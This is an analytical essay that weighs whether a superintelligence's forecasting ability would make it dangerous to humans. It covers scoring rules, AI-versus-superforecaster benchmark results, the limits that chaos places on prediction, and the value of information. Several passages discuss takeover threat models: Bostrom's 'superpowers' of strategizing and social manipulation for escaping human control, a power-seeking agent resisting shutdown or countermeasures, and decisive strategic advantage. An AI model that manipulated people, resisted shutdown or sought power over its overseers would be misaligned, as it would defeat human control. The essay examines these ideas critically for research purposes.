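# Whether a superintelligence's ability to predict would make it dangerous to humans

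## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and researchers have disagreed ever since about how dangerous such a system would be. One argument for danger is that a superintelligence would predict events and people's behaviour better than anyone else, and that the best predictor would also be the best survivor. The argument has four premises and a conclusion. The titles in brackets refer to the later sections that test each one.

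1. A superintelligence would predict the world far more accurately than humans do. (*How accurate AI forecasting is and what limits it*)
2. Better prediction gives better action. (*When a better forecast leads to better action*; *Whether a system built only to predict could be dangerous*)
3. Whoever acts best survives and gains the upper hand. (*Whether the best predictor is the best survivor*; *What predicting an opponent is worth*)
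4. People are among the things a superintelligence would predict, so it could manipulate them. (*Whether a model of human behaviour makes people steerable*; *How much persuasion by AI depends on predicting the individual*)
5. Such a system is therefore dangerous to humans. (*What the evidence supports about prediction and danger*)

The argument has two routes to its conclusion, one through competition and one through manipulation, and either could hold if the other failed. Both lack a premise about the system's goals. A system might predict better than anyone else and never act, or act only in ways its users welcome. To show that the system would be dangerous, a defender of the argument has to add that it pursues some goal and that this goal conflicts with human interests.

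### Where the idea comes from

In an interview with the Poggio Lab, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas traces the idea that brains exist to predict back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist. On this account, a brain forecasts several futures, one for each thing the animal might do, and picks the best. Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) extends the idea to the single neuron, which, like any other living thing, exists to "predict and bring about its own continued existence".

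That phrase has two verbs, and the second matters more, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the best predictor lives longest. In the book's example, the chemical dopamine signals that food is near, and the neuron learns to fire at moments that raise future dopamine. Predicting dopamine does not feed the animal, but the firing helps to because it changes what the animal does.

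Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo makes this gap explicit in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Chen objects to defining intelligence as the ability to predict, because that definition would rate two people as equally intelligent if both expect rain but only one takes an umbrella. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent, which most people would not. Chen therefore defines intelligence as predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the prediction. The added ingredient, "gainability", consists of thinking up available actions and judging how good their results would be. Chen holds that a creature without it has no survival advantage. If that is right, we cannot infer that the best predictor will be the best survivor without premise 2.

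Writers on AI risk defined intelligence in terms of action. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, a 2011 chapter of the online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, divided by the resources spent. It divides by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars would let anyone achieve far more without making them more intelligent. The example also matters for premise 3, because a party can gain the upper hand through resources as well as foresight.

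Bostrom's book then listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarises them. Two are early versions of the premises above: strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition, and social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

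Grace's guide also gives an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans an enormous gain in power over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and wondered whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Joseph Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but grants a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He notes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

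### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute joined the two strands in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. On the book's website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Intelligence is likewise defined by the work it does, which Yudkowsky and Soares divide into predicting and steering. Steering means choosing actions that bring the world into a state one is aiming at. The stock market predicts, in that today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers, in that it gets the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent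 tries.

Systems that predict well have much less room to differ than systems that steer well. If several systems are trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky, the good ones will all expect blue, grey or the dark of night, and none will expect plaid, because their predictions are checked against the same sky. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that minds with the same information converge on the same forecasts as they improve. Skilled steerers may still pursue different outcomes, as two equally able generals on opposing sides do. An observer who sees Bob end up with a pineapple pizza therefore cannot tell whether he steered well without knowing what he likes.

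In their version of the argument, the danger arises because more data and computing power tend to correct a system's mistaken predictions, but nothing comparable moves its aim towards what humans would want. That seems right, but the claim about predictions applies only to questions whose answers are eventually observed. Nobody ever observes what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted, so two forecasters with equally good records can go on disagreeing about it.

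Yudkowsky and Soares support the division between prediction and steering with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, they say that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. (The original theorem takes the probabilities as given; Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives beliefs and utilities together.) Evidence constrains the beliefs but not the utility function. Aesop's fox illustrates the waste. It lets its failure to reach the grapes change its prediction of how they taste, decides they are sour, and will now refuse them even when a better jumper offers to fetch them for almost nothing. The theorem concerns behaviour, however, and does not establish that a real system has separate parts for prediction and steering. Yudkowsky and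 Soares deny that AIs divide so neatly, and they hold that superhuman prediction would itself require steering, a claim other writers dispute.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the magazine Reason, criticizes the book for building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The criticism has some merit. If "more intelligent" already means "better at predicting and steering", premise 2 is true by definition, and nobody has to show that a better forecaster gets more done. This is a reason to state premise 1 in terms of prediction alone, so that the link to action needs an argument.

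Chess may overstate the link. A human who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win, and *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on the book's website, extends the point to AIs that steer the real world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think games are a misleading example, because chess rewards fast sequential calculation and most real tasks do not. They think what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that technology has given modern humans far more of it than their ancestors had, with little change in biology.

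They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance sets a minimum error rate in both areas and that humans are already close to it. If true, this prediction would undercut both premise 1 and premise 4. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, put leading systems about level with the people whose forecasts of world events are consistently among the most accurate, so meaningful further improvement would contradict the forecasting part of the prediction.

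### How to score a forecast

Prediction accuracy means how closely stated probabilities match what happens, and it is measured with a scoring rule. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance. The score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Some versions, such as the one in the online text *Scoring Rules*, add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles the scores to 0.08 and 1.28.

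The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if it rains and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it stays dry. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users by the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

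Both are also proper scoring rules. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster really gives to rain and *q* the one the forecaster announces. The expected loss is

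*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The announced number, *q*, appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. When *p* is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for honestly announcing 80%, 0.20 for announcing 100% and 0.25 for announcing 50%. A forecaster can shrink the second term only by learning something that moves *p* closer to 0 or 1.

Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the loss is again smallest at *q* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected loss of about 0.50 if they announce 80% and about 0.54 if they announce 90%. If they announce 100% and the event doesn't happen, the loss is −ln 0, which is infinite. Both proofs assume that the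 announcement doesn't affect the outcome, which is a safe assumption for rain but less safe for a bank run.

Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. Suppose a trainer rewards a system in proportion to the probability it gave to the true answer. A system whose real estimate is 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average by reporting it, and 0.80 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who give 0.64 for the honest report because they omit the second product, but exaggeration scores higher either way. They favour the logarithmic rule because it gives the same total however one divides a question. If a blue sky has a probability of 0.8, and dry ground under a blue sky has a probability of 0.5, then "blue and dry" has a probability of 0.4. Its logarithmic loss of 0.92 is the sum of the losses for the two parts, 0.22 and 0.69,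 apart from rounding. AI developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

A scoring rule thus gives "better predictor" an exact but narrow meaning, because it scores only the forecasts. If Chen's two walkers both said 80%, each gets a loss of 0.04, even though only one of them stayed dry.

### Agents, advantage and manipulation

An agent is a system that steers toward goals and has some means of acting on them. According to Carlsmith, an agent uses a model of how its actions affect the world to pick actions whose results rate highly by its objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is an agent in this sense. A thermostat is not, and neither is a language model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt called for one, since the system has to select the plan in order to advance an objective.

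Even a capable agent may pose no threat outside its own domain. Carlsmith adds a condition, "strategic awareness", which a system meets if its model of the world is good enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining more computing power, or from humans trying to turn it off. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because it models only the game of Go.

The "upper hand" in premise 3 is a strategic advantage, a lead that lets one party get its way despite resistance from others. Bostrom's stronger term, *decisive* strategic advantage, means a lead big enough for complete world domination. Both depend on what the other parties can do, whereas a Brier score, which measures forecast accuracy, doesn't depend on how well others forecast. A system could therefore improve its forecasts every year and still become weaker relative to its rivals if they improved faster or had more resources.

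Manipulation is influence on beliefs or choices that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Changing someone's mind with a sound argument or an accurate warning is therefore not manipulation. Predicting a choice also differs from influencing it. A shopkeeper who knows that a regular customer will buy a newspaper tomorrow has not made the customer buy it, and may not know how to get the customer to buy a different one.

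### Two kinds of survivor

"Survives" in premise 3 has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is to remain after selection. The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes an experiment in which Agüera y Arcas let random bytes interact in a programming language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, more complex programs appeared because some had begun to copy themselves, though nothing in the mixture was trying to last. Severin Field's *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds* (2026) refers to this kind of survival when it warns that humans could lose to AIs through natural selection.

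The other meaning is to actively preserve oneself. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) predicts that smarter-than-human AI will be better than humans at protecting both itself and its goals. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to resist cleanup. A power-seeking agent would try to resist, and might respond to each countermeasure with its own. Pathogens and computer viruses fall in between, because evolution or a programmer has shaped them to spread but they do not plan.

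The two meanings require different evidence, and a measure of predictive accuracy such as a Brier score is not enough to settle either. A claim about selection depends on which traits help a system survive in its environment. For AI systems, that environment is largely developers and customers, who keep what is useful to them, and that may or may not be the most accurate forecaster. A claim about self-preservation depends on whether the system has a goal that a shutdown would keep it from achieving.

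### The case of the navigation app

A navigation app shows how prediction differs from steering and power. Say that at five o'clock it gives an 80% chance of a jam on a bridge at half past five, and the jam forms. The Brier loss for that forecast is 0.04. Traffic is a stable, data-rich pattern, the kind for which Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council considers current AI well suited, and over a year the app might predict jams better than every taxi driver in the city. But it cannot clear the bridge. The forecast doesn't help a driver already stuck there. A driver who has not yet left home can use it to take the tunnel, but the driver does the steering and chooses the destination. A traffic engineer who forecasts less accurately but controls the signals has more power over the jam than the app does.

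The app may well be a survivor in the sense of selection, because people keep the accurate app and delete the others, but it does nothing to stay on anyone's phone. Reporting a real jam doesn't manipulate anyone, but the app would manipulate drivers if its owner had it show an invented jam to keep cars out of a street whose residents had paid for quiet. The trick would work partly because the app had been right so often, but the aim would come from the owner.

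Self-driving cars go further than a navigation app because they also steer. As Carlsmith understands them, they combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. That makes some of them agents, though they lack the broad model of the world that strategic awareness requires. To explain why developers keep giving software this kind of control, Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says that people really want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice from Google Maps about which way to drive.

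## How accurate AI forecasting is and what limits it

Nobody can test premise 1 directly, but AI systems now answer the same forecasting questions as the best human forecasters, and by the summer of 2026 the two groups were about equally accurate. How much more accurate AI could become depends on how much of the future anyone could know in advance.

### The record against human forecasters

The most direct comparison between AI and human forecasters comes from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss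 each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that window and could not see what the professionals had said.

Metaculus then pooled each side into a team. It chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that a lucky run on the shared ones could not get a bot into the team. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the head-to-head score was

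100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. This is the gap between two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means parity, and a negative number means that the humans did better. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that then happened, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it about 59%.

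Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score for six seasons:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
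| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (worked back from the p-value) |

The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and for spring 2026 do not overlap, so the bots almost certainly gained ground in between. It is less certain that they reached parity. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart by luck in about 94% of seasons, but this does not show that the teams were equally good. The summer interval is wider than the spring one and is consistent with a lead of several points for either side.

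Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, when four professionals beat every bot. Since the two teams scored about the same, pooling probably helped the bots more than it helped the professionals, who had already been reading each other's comments.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method to reach its July 2026 finding of parity. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, mixes "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, with "market" questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41) and ranked above their median forecast on the market questions, which no AI had done before. But the institute last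 collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AIs have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

Good Judgment, a company that provides human forecasts to decision-makers, has a commercial interest in how AI compares with human forecasters, but some of its criticisms are fair. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the worry that the old human baseline and the many data-heavy questions favour AI. Its *Not So Fast* adds that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data lookups, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just repackaging market prices.

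Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date, and the search tool blocked known prediction-market sites. The prediction market Polymarket had prices for 54 of the questions. On those, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The result suggests that an AI can reach the market's accuracy without looking up the price, though 54 questions is a small sample and these were not the systems at the top of ForecastBench.

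On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AIs also came second and fifth, in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The win is weaker evidence than the head-to-head scores, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the Cup rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours anything that can update its forecasts around the clock. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

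### How an AI forecaster works

Most of these systems are ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research with prompts and tools. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, helper processes that each research part of a question. After five minutes it gave a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including a treatment that worked against more than 200 viruses and public willingness to use it regularly for a mild illness. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts may share a mistake, and nobody can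 score them until 2040.

A much simpler design also does fairly well. Metaculus runs bots that search the news, put what they find into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to note how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In the spring season, Metaculus ran eight pairs of these bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the version that reasoned more won every time. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of that result would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, though the comparisons were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

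The stronger entrants do more research and use more models. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each, filters the results for relevance and date, and has several models forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. This kind of engineering, known as scaffolding, has become more important. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. After surveying 39 bot makers about the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the strongest models.

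Combining forecasts helps because some of the errors cancel, but only those that the forecasters do not share. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* such forecasts then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of a single forecast's, and averaging 274 reduces it to just above 50%. Adding one good forecaster who makes unusual mistakes can therefore improve the average more than adding dozens who make the usual ones. The maker of one open-source bot added the model Grok to its ensemble for this reason. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

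De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour a model can complete analysis that would take de Neufville a week, and for one Cup question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Humans often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI has to do so less often. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Across their eight models, accuracy without search was a poor predictor of how much a model would gain from searching, but the number of pages it read correlated closely with the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and ranked fourth with search.

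### Where AI forecasting is weaker or untested

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The Metaculus Cup, for example, runs for four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this. Researchers could in principle avoid the wait by training a model only on text written before some past date and having it forecast what came next. A later post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls this the dream experiment.

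The same post discusses conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters. Weakness on conditional questions matters because choosing between plans requires comparing what would follow from each. Even a good conditional forecast does not always show what a plan would cause, since the two events may be linked by a common cause.

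Both human and AI forecasters have found AI progress hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The 5% forecast therefore had a Brier loss of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

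One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But top forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts count this as one big error rather than many small ones, because different AI capabilities rise together, and they expect future forecasts to be about right. Others suspect the method good forecasters usually use, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Metaculus prompts its bots to do much the same. This works when the world changes slowly, but AI has been changing quickly. Telling a system to assume faster progress does not fix the problem. The institute's experts said that an AI asked to adopt such a view raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from it.

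This gap is a difficulty for premise 1, because the argument is about a predictor operating in a world that advanced AI is rapidly changing, which is where today's forecasters have the worst record.

### A prediction from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. Forecasting bots were far behind humans at the time and have since caught up, which is still consistent with the prediction.

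The Cup result is some evidence against it, but the head-to-head scores are not yet evidence either way. Their rise from −20 to about zero is consistent with AI being on its way past the professionals, and also with AI having reached a ceiling where the professionals already were. The headline scores also mix geopolitics with sport, prices and company filings. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, search improved forecasts in most areas, but on average it made little difference to geopolitical forecasts or made them worse, perhaps because the available coverage was mostly commentary and rival predictions.

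A more decisive test is coming soon. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected from the trend that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If the ceiling is where Narayanan and Kapoor put it, the scores should instead stay near zero. "Meaningfully" leaves some room for argument, but a bot lead as large as the professionals' lead in 2025 would surely count as meaningful.

Even if AI forecasts stop getting more accurate, they are cheaper than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. An AI forecast costs $8, so the same money buys more than a thousand of them, and people can now ask questions that nobody would have paid a team of humans to answer.

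### Noise, missing data and computing cost

Forecasting does have a minimum error rate of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, which is the term *p*(1 − *p*) in the expected Brier loss, where *p* is the event's true probability. For an event with a true probability of 30%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.21.

Nobody observes an event's true probability, *p*, so we can't tell from a score alone how much of the loss was avoidable. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had about 31% less squared error than a forecaster who always said 50%. Its Brier score was about 0.17, which a flawless forecaster would also get if every event had a true probability of 22% or 78%. The models did worse than a constant 50% on about a quarter of the questions, but that flawless forecaster would also do worse on the 22% of questions where the less likely outcome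 happened.

The models' research logs are more informative because they contain identifiable mistakes. Some were avoidable: several models trusted a launch date from social media over a newer official statement, and some applied a fact about one coin's production schedule to another coin. In another case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models followed the consensus. A better forecaster with the same sources might have done no better.

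How much of an outcome counts as chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. One of the questions, posed on 1 July, was whether British economic growth would be faster in the second quarter than in the first. The quarter was already over, but the official estimate was not due until 13 August, so much of the uncertainty was about things that had already happened and that somebody could have measured. A forecaster with access to enough company accounts could have beaten a cleverer one who had only the newspapers. The minimum error rate therefore applies to a given body of information, and a system that gathers more information can get below it.

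Computing power also limits forecasting. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors that interact, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider, which a computer can do easily, though a person would find it tedious. With 300 factors, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any forecaster has to ignore most of them, so a superintelligence would have to be good at choosing which ones to ignore.

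### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so that a tiny mistake about the present becomes a large one about the future. If an initial error *e*₀ doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

If the errors in a weather forecast double every *T* days, an initial error *e*₀ grows to *E*, the size at which the forecast stops being useful, after *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days. If errors double every two days, extending the forecast by ten days requires starting measurements 2⁵ = 32 times as precise, and each further ten days requires another factor of 32. Measurements a billion times as precise would extend the forecast by about thirty doublings, or sixty days. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

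In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson conclude that chaotic systems, such as the weather, offer "diminishing returns to intelligence". They report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. The Hindustan Times puts the limit imposed by chaos at about 15 days. Better instruments and computers can push forecasts towards that limit but not far past it, because measurements are never perfect and quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects things we can see.

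Chaos leaves some things predictable. July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such averages better than humans and might find patterns humans have missed. In some systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

How far any of this applies to people is much less clear. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. They say it is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. For societies, nobody has a doubling time to put into the formula. Chandak, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, accept that there is a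 limit to how predictable social systems are, but say nobody yet knows where it is.

### Whether humans are close to the ceiling

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI would find it hard to improve its ability to predict by working on itself. Benthall is criticizing Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement a system makes to its own intelligence helps it make the next. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it and *R* is "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall notes that recalcitrance may also grow, for instance because the system makes the easy improvements first. If both grow in proportion to intelligence, intelligence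 increases at a constant speed and there is no explosion.

Benthall then asks what could make a predictor better, treating it as a system that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. There are four possibilities:

- It could compute the update more accurately, but no calculation can be better than exact.
- It could compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
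- It could get better data, which has no known limit but which it has to collect from the world.

A predictor can improve only to a limited extent by rewriting its own code, and further improvement requires more hardware and more data. Benthall concludes that public concern should shift from runaway self-improvement to who has access to data.

The argument is about what it takes to make better predictions, and it leaves open how useful they would be. It has two weaknesses as a reason not to worry. First, the limits on accuracy and speed constrain only a system that has nearly reached them, and Benthall does not show that any system has. Second, an AI can improve in ways other than modifying itself. Today's forecasting systems already search the web, and Mantic gives its AI paywalled datasets. Benthall's claim about where further gains will come from is better supported. Without search, every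 model that Wang and colleagues tested was less accurate than the market, and the best ones matched it only when they could search.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* responds to writers who argue, much as Heninger and Johnson do, that an unpredictable world makes extra intelligence less and less useful. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but argues that humans may be far from them. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though some of the superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on it and so probably did not consider vastly more factors. If errors grew so fast that extra skill hardly helped, no group of people should have been able to see three times as far ahead as another.

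Sotala also suggests that AI might do better still because computer models can include thousands of variables. When people imagine how a situation will unfold, they tend to handle about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. Using just three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange), one professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, while weaker experts named two and mostly relied on their political views. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did, which a model with one more variable might have caught.

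This shows that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit of possible accuracy. It is weaker evidence about superforecasters, whom AI has now caught up with. They may be close to the limit, or they may only be the best that people can do with a few hours of attention a day. De Neufville leans towards the second view, because AI systems still have faults that look fixable, such as failing to read some web pages that a person can open. That view seems more likely to be right for questions where the relevant facts are public but scattered, and less likely where the outcome depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

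### Planning around the unpredictable

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post thought that limits on prediction would matter less than they seem to. One replied that people cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build and plan to cope with whatever weather comes. Heninger and Johnson had used pinball as an example of chaos, and the same reader pointed out that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Another reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans instead of forecasts, so that it could look for plans that do not require predicting unpredictable events.

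A planner can manage a chaotic system without long-range forecasts if it can keep measuring and correcting. If errors double every two days, they grow 32-fold over a ten-day plan that is never adjusted. If the planner measures every day and has enough control to correct the errors it finds, they grow only by a factor of √2, about 1.4, between corrections.

A limit on prediction does not set an equal limit on what a superintelligence could achieve, because it could correct its actions frequently. But frequent correction also helps poor forecasters, and a poor forecaster who can adjust every day may do better than a brilliant one who can act only once. This weakens the argument that a superintelligence's ability to predict would make it dangerous.

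## When a better forecast leads to better action

According to premise 2, better prediction leads to better action. Decision theorists measure how far this holds in a given case by calculating the value of information, which is how much better the best choice made with a forecast turns out, on average, than the best choice made without it. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is more useful than another, and the engineer Ronald Howard showed in 1966 how to calculate what a forecast is worth before paying for it.

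### The price of a storm warning

Suppose a storm has a 5% chance of hitting a coastal town. Evacuating causes a loss of 1 unit. A hit causes a loss of 10 units if people have stayed and no further loss if they have left. Without a forecast, people should stay, because the average loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units if they stay and 1 unit if they leave.

Now suppose a weather service sounds an alarm before 80% of the storms that hit and 5% of those that miss. If the town leaves at every alarm, it leaves 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of the time, at an average cost of 0.0875. Hits without an alarm happen 1% of the time and add 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to that cost. With a perfect forecast, the town would leave only before real hits.

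| Situation | Expected cost | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.5 | – |
| Alarm before 80% of hits, 5% false alarms | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Any forecast, but nobody can evacuate | 0.5 | 0 |

The imperfect service provides more than two-thirds of the value of a perfect one, so the town gains more from getting it than it could from all later improvements. No forecast helps if the only road out is under water.

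In general, let *U*(*a*) be the expected benefit of taking action *a* without a forecast, and *U*(*a*, *s*) the expected benefit of taking it after receiving forecast *s*. The value of the information is then

*V* = average over *s* of [max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of *U*(*a*).

Both terms are calculated using the best available action, so if there is only one action, *V* is zero however good the forecast is. *V* is never negative for someone who understands the forecast and can ignore it, provided nobody else reacts to the fact that they have it.

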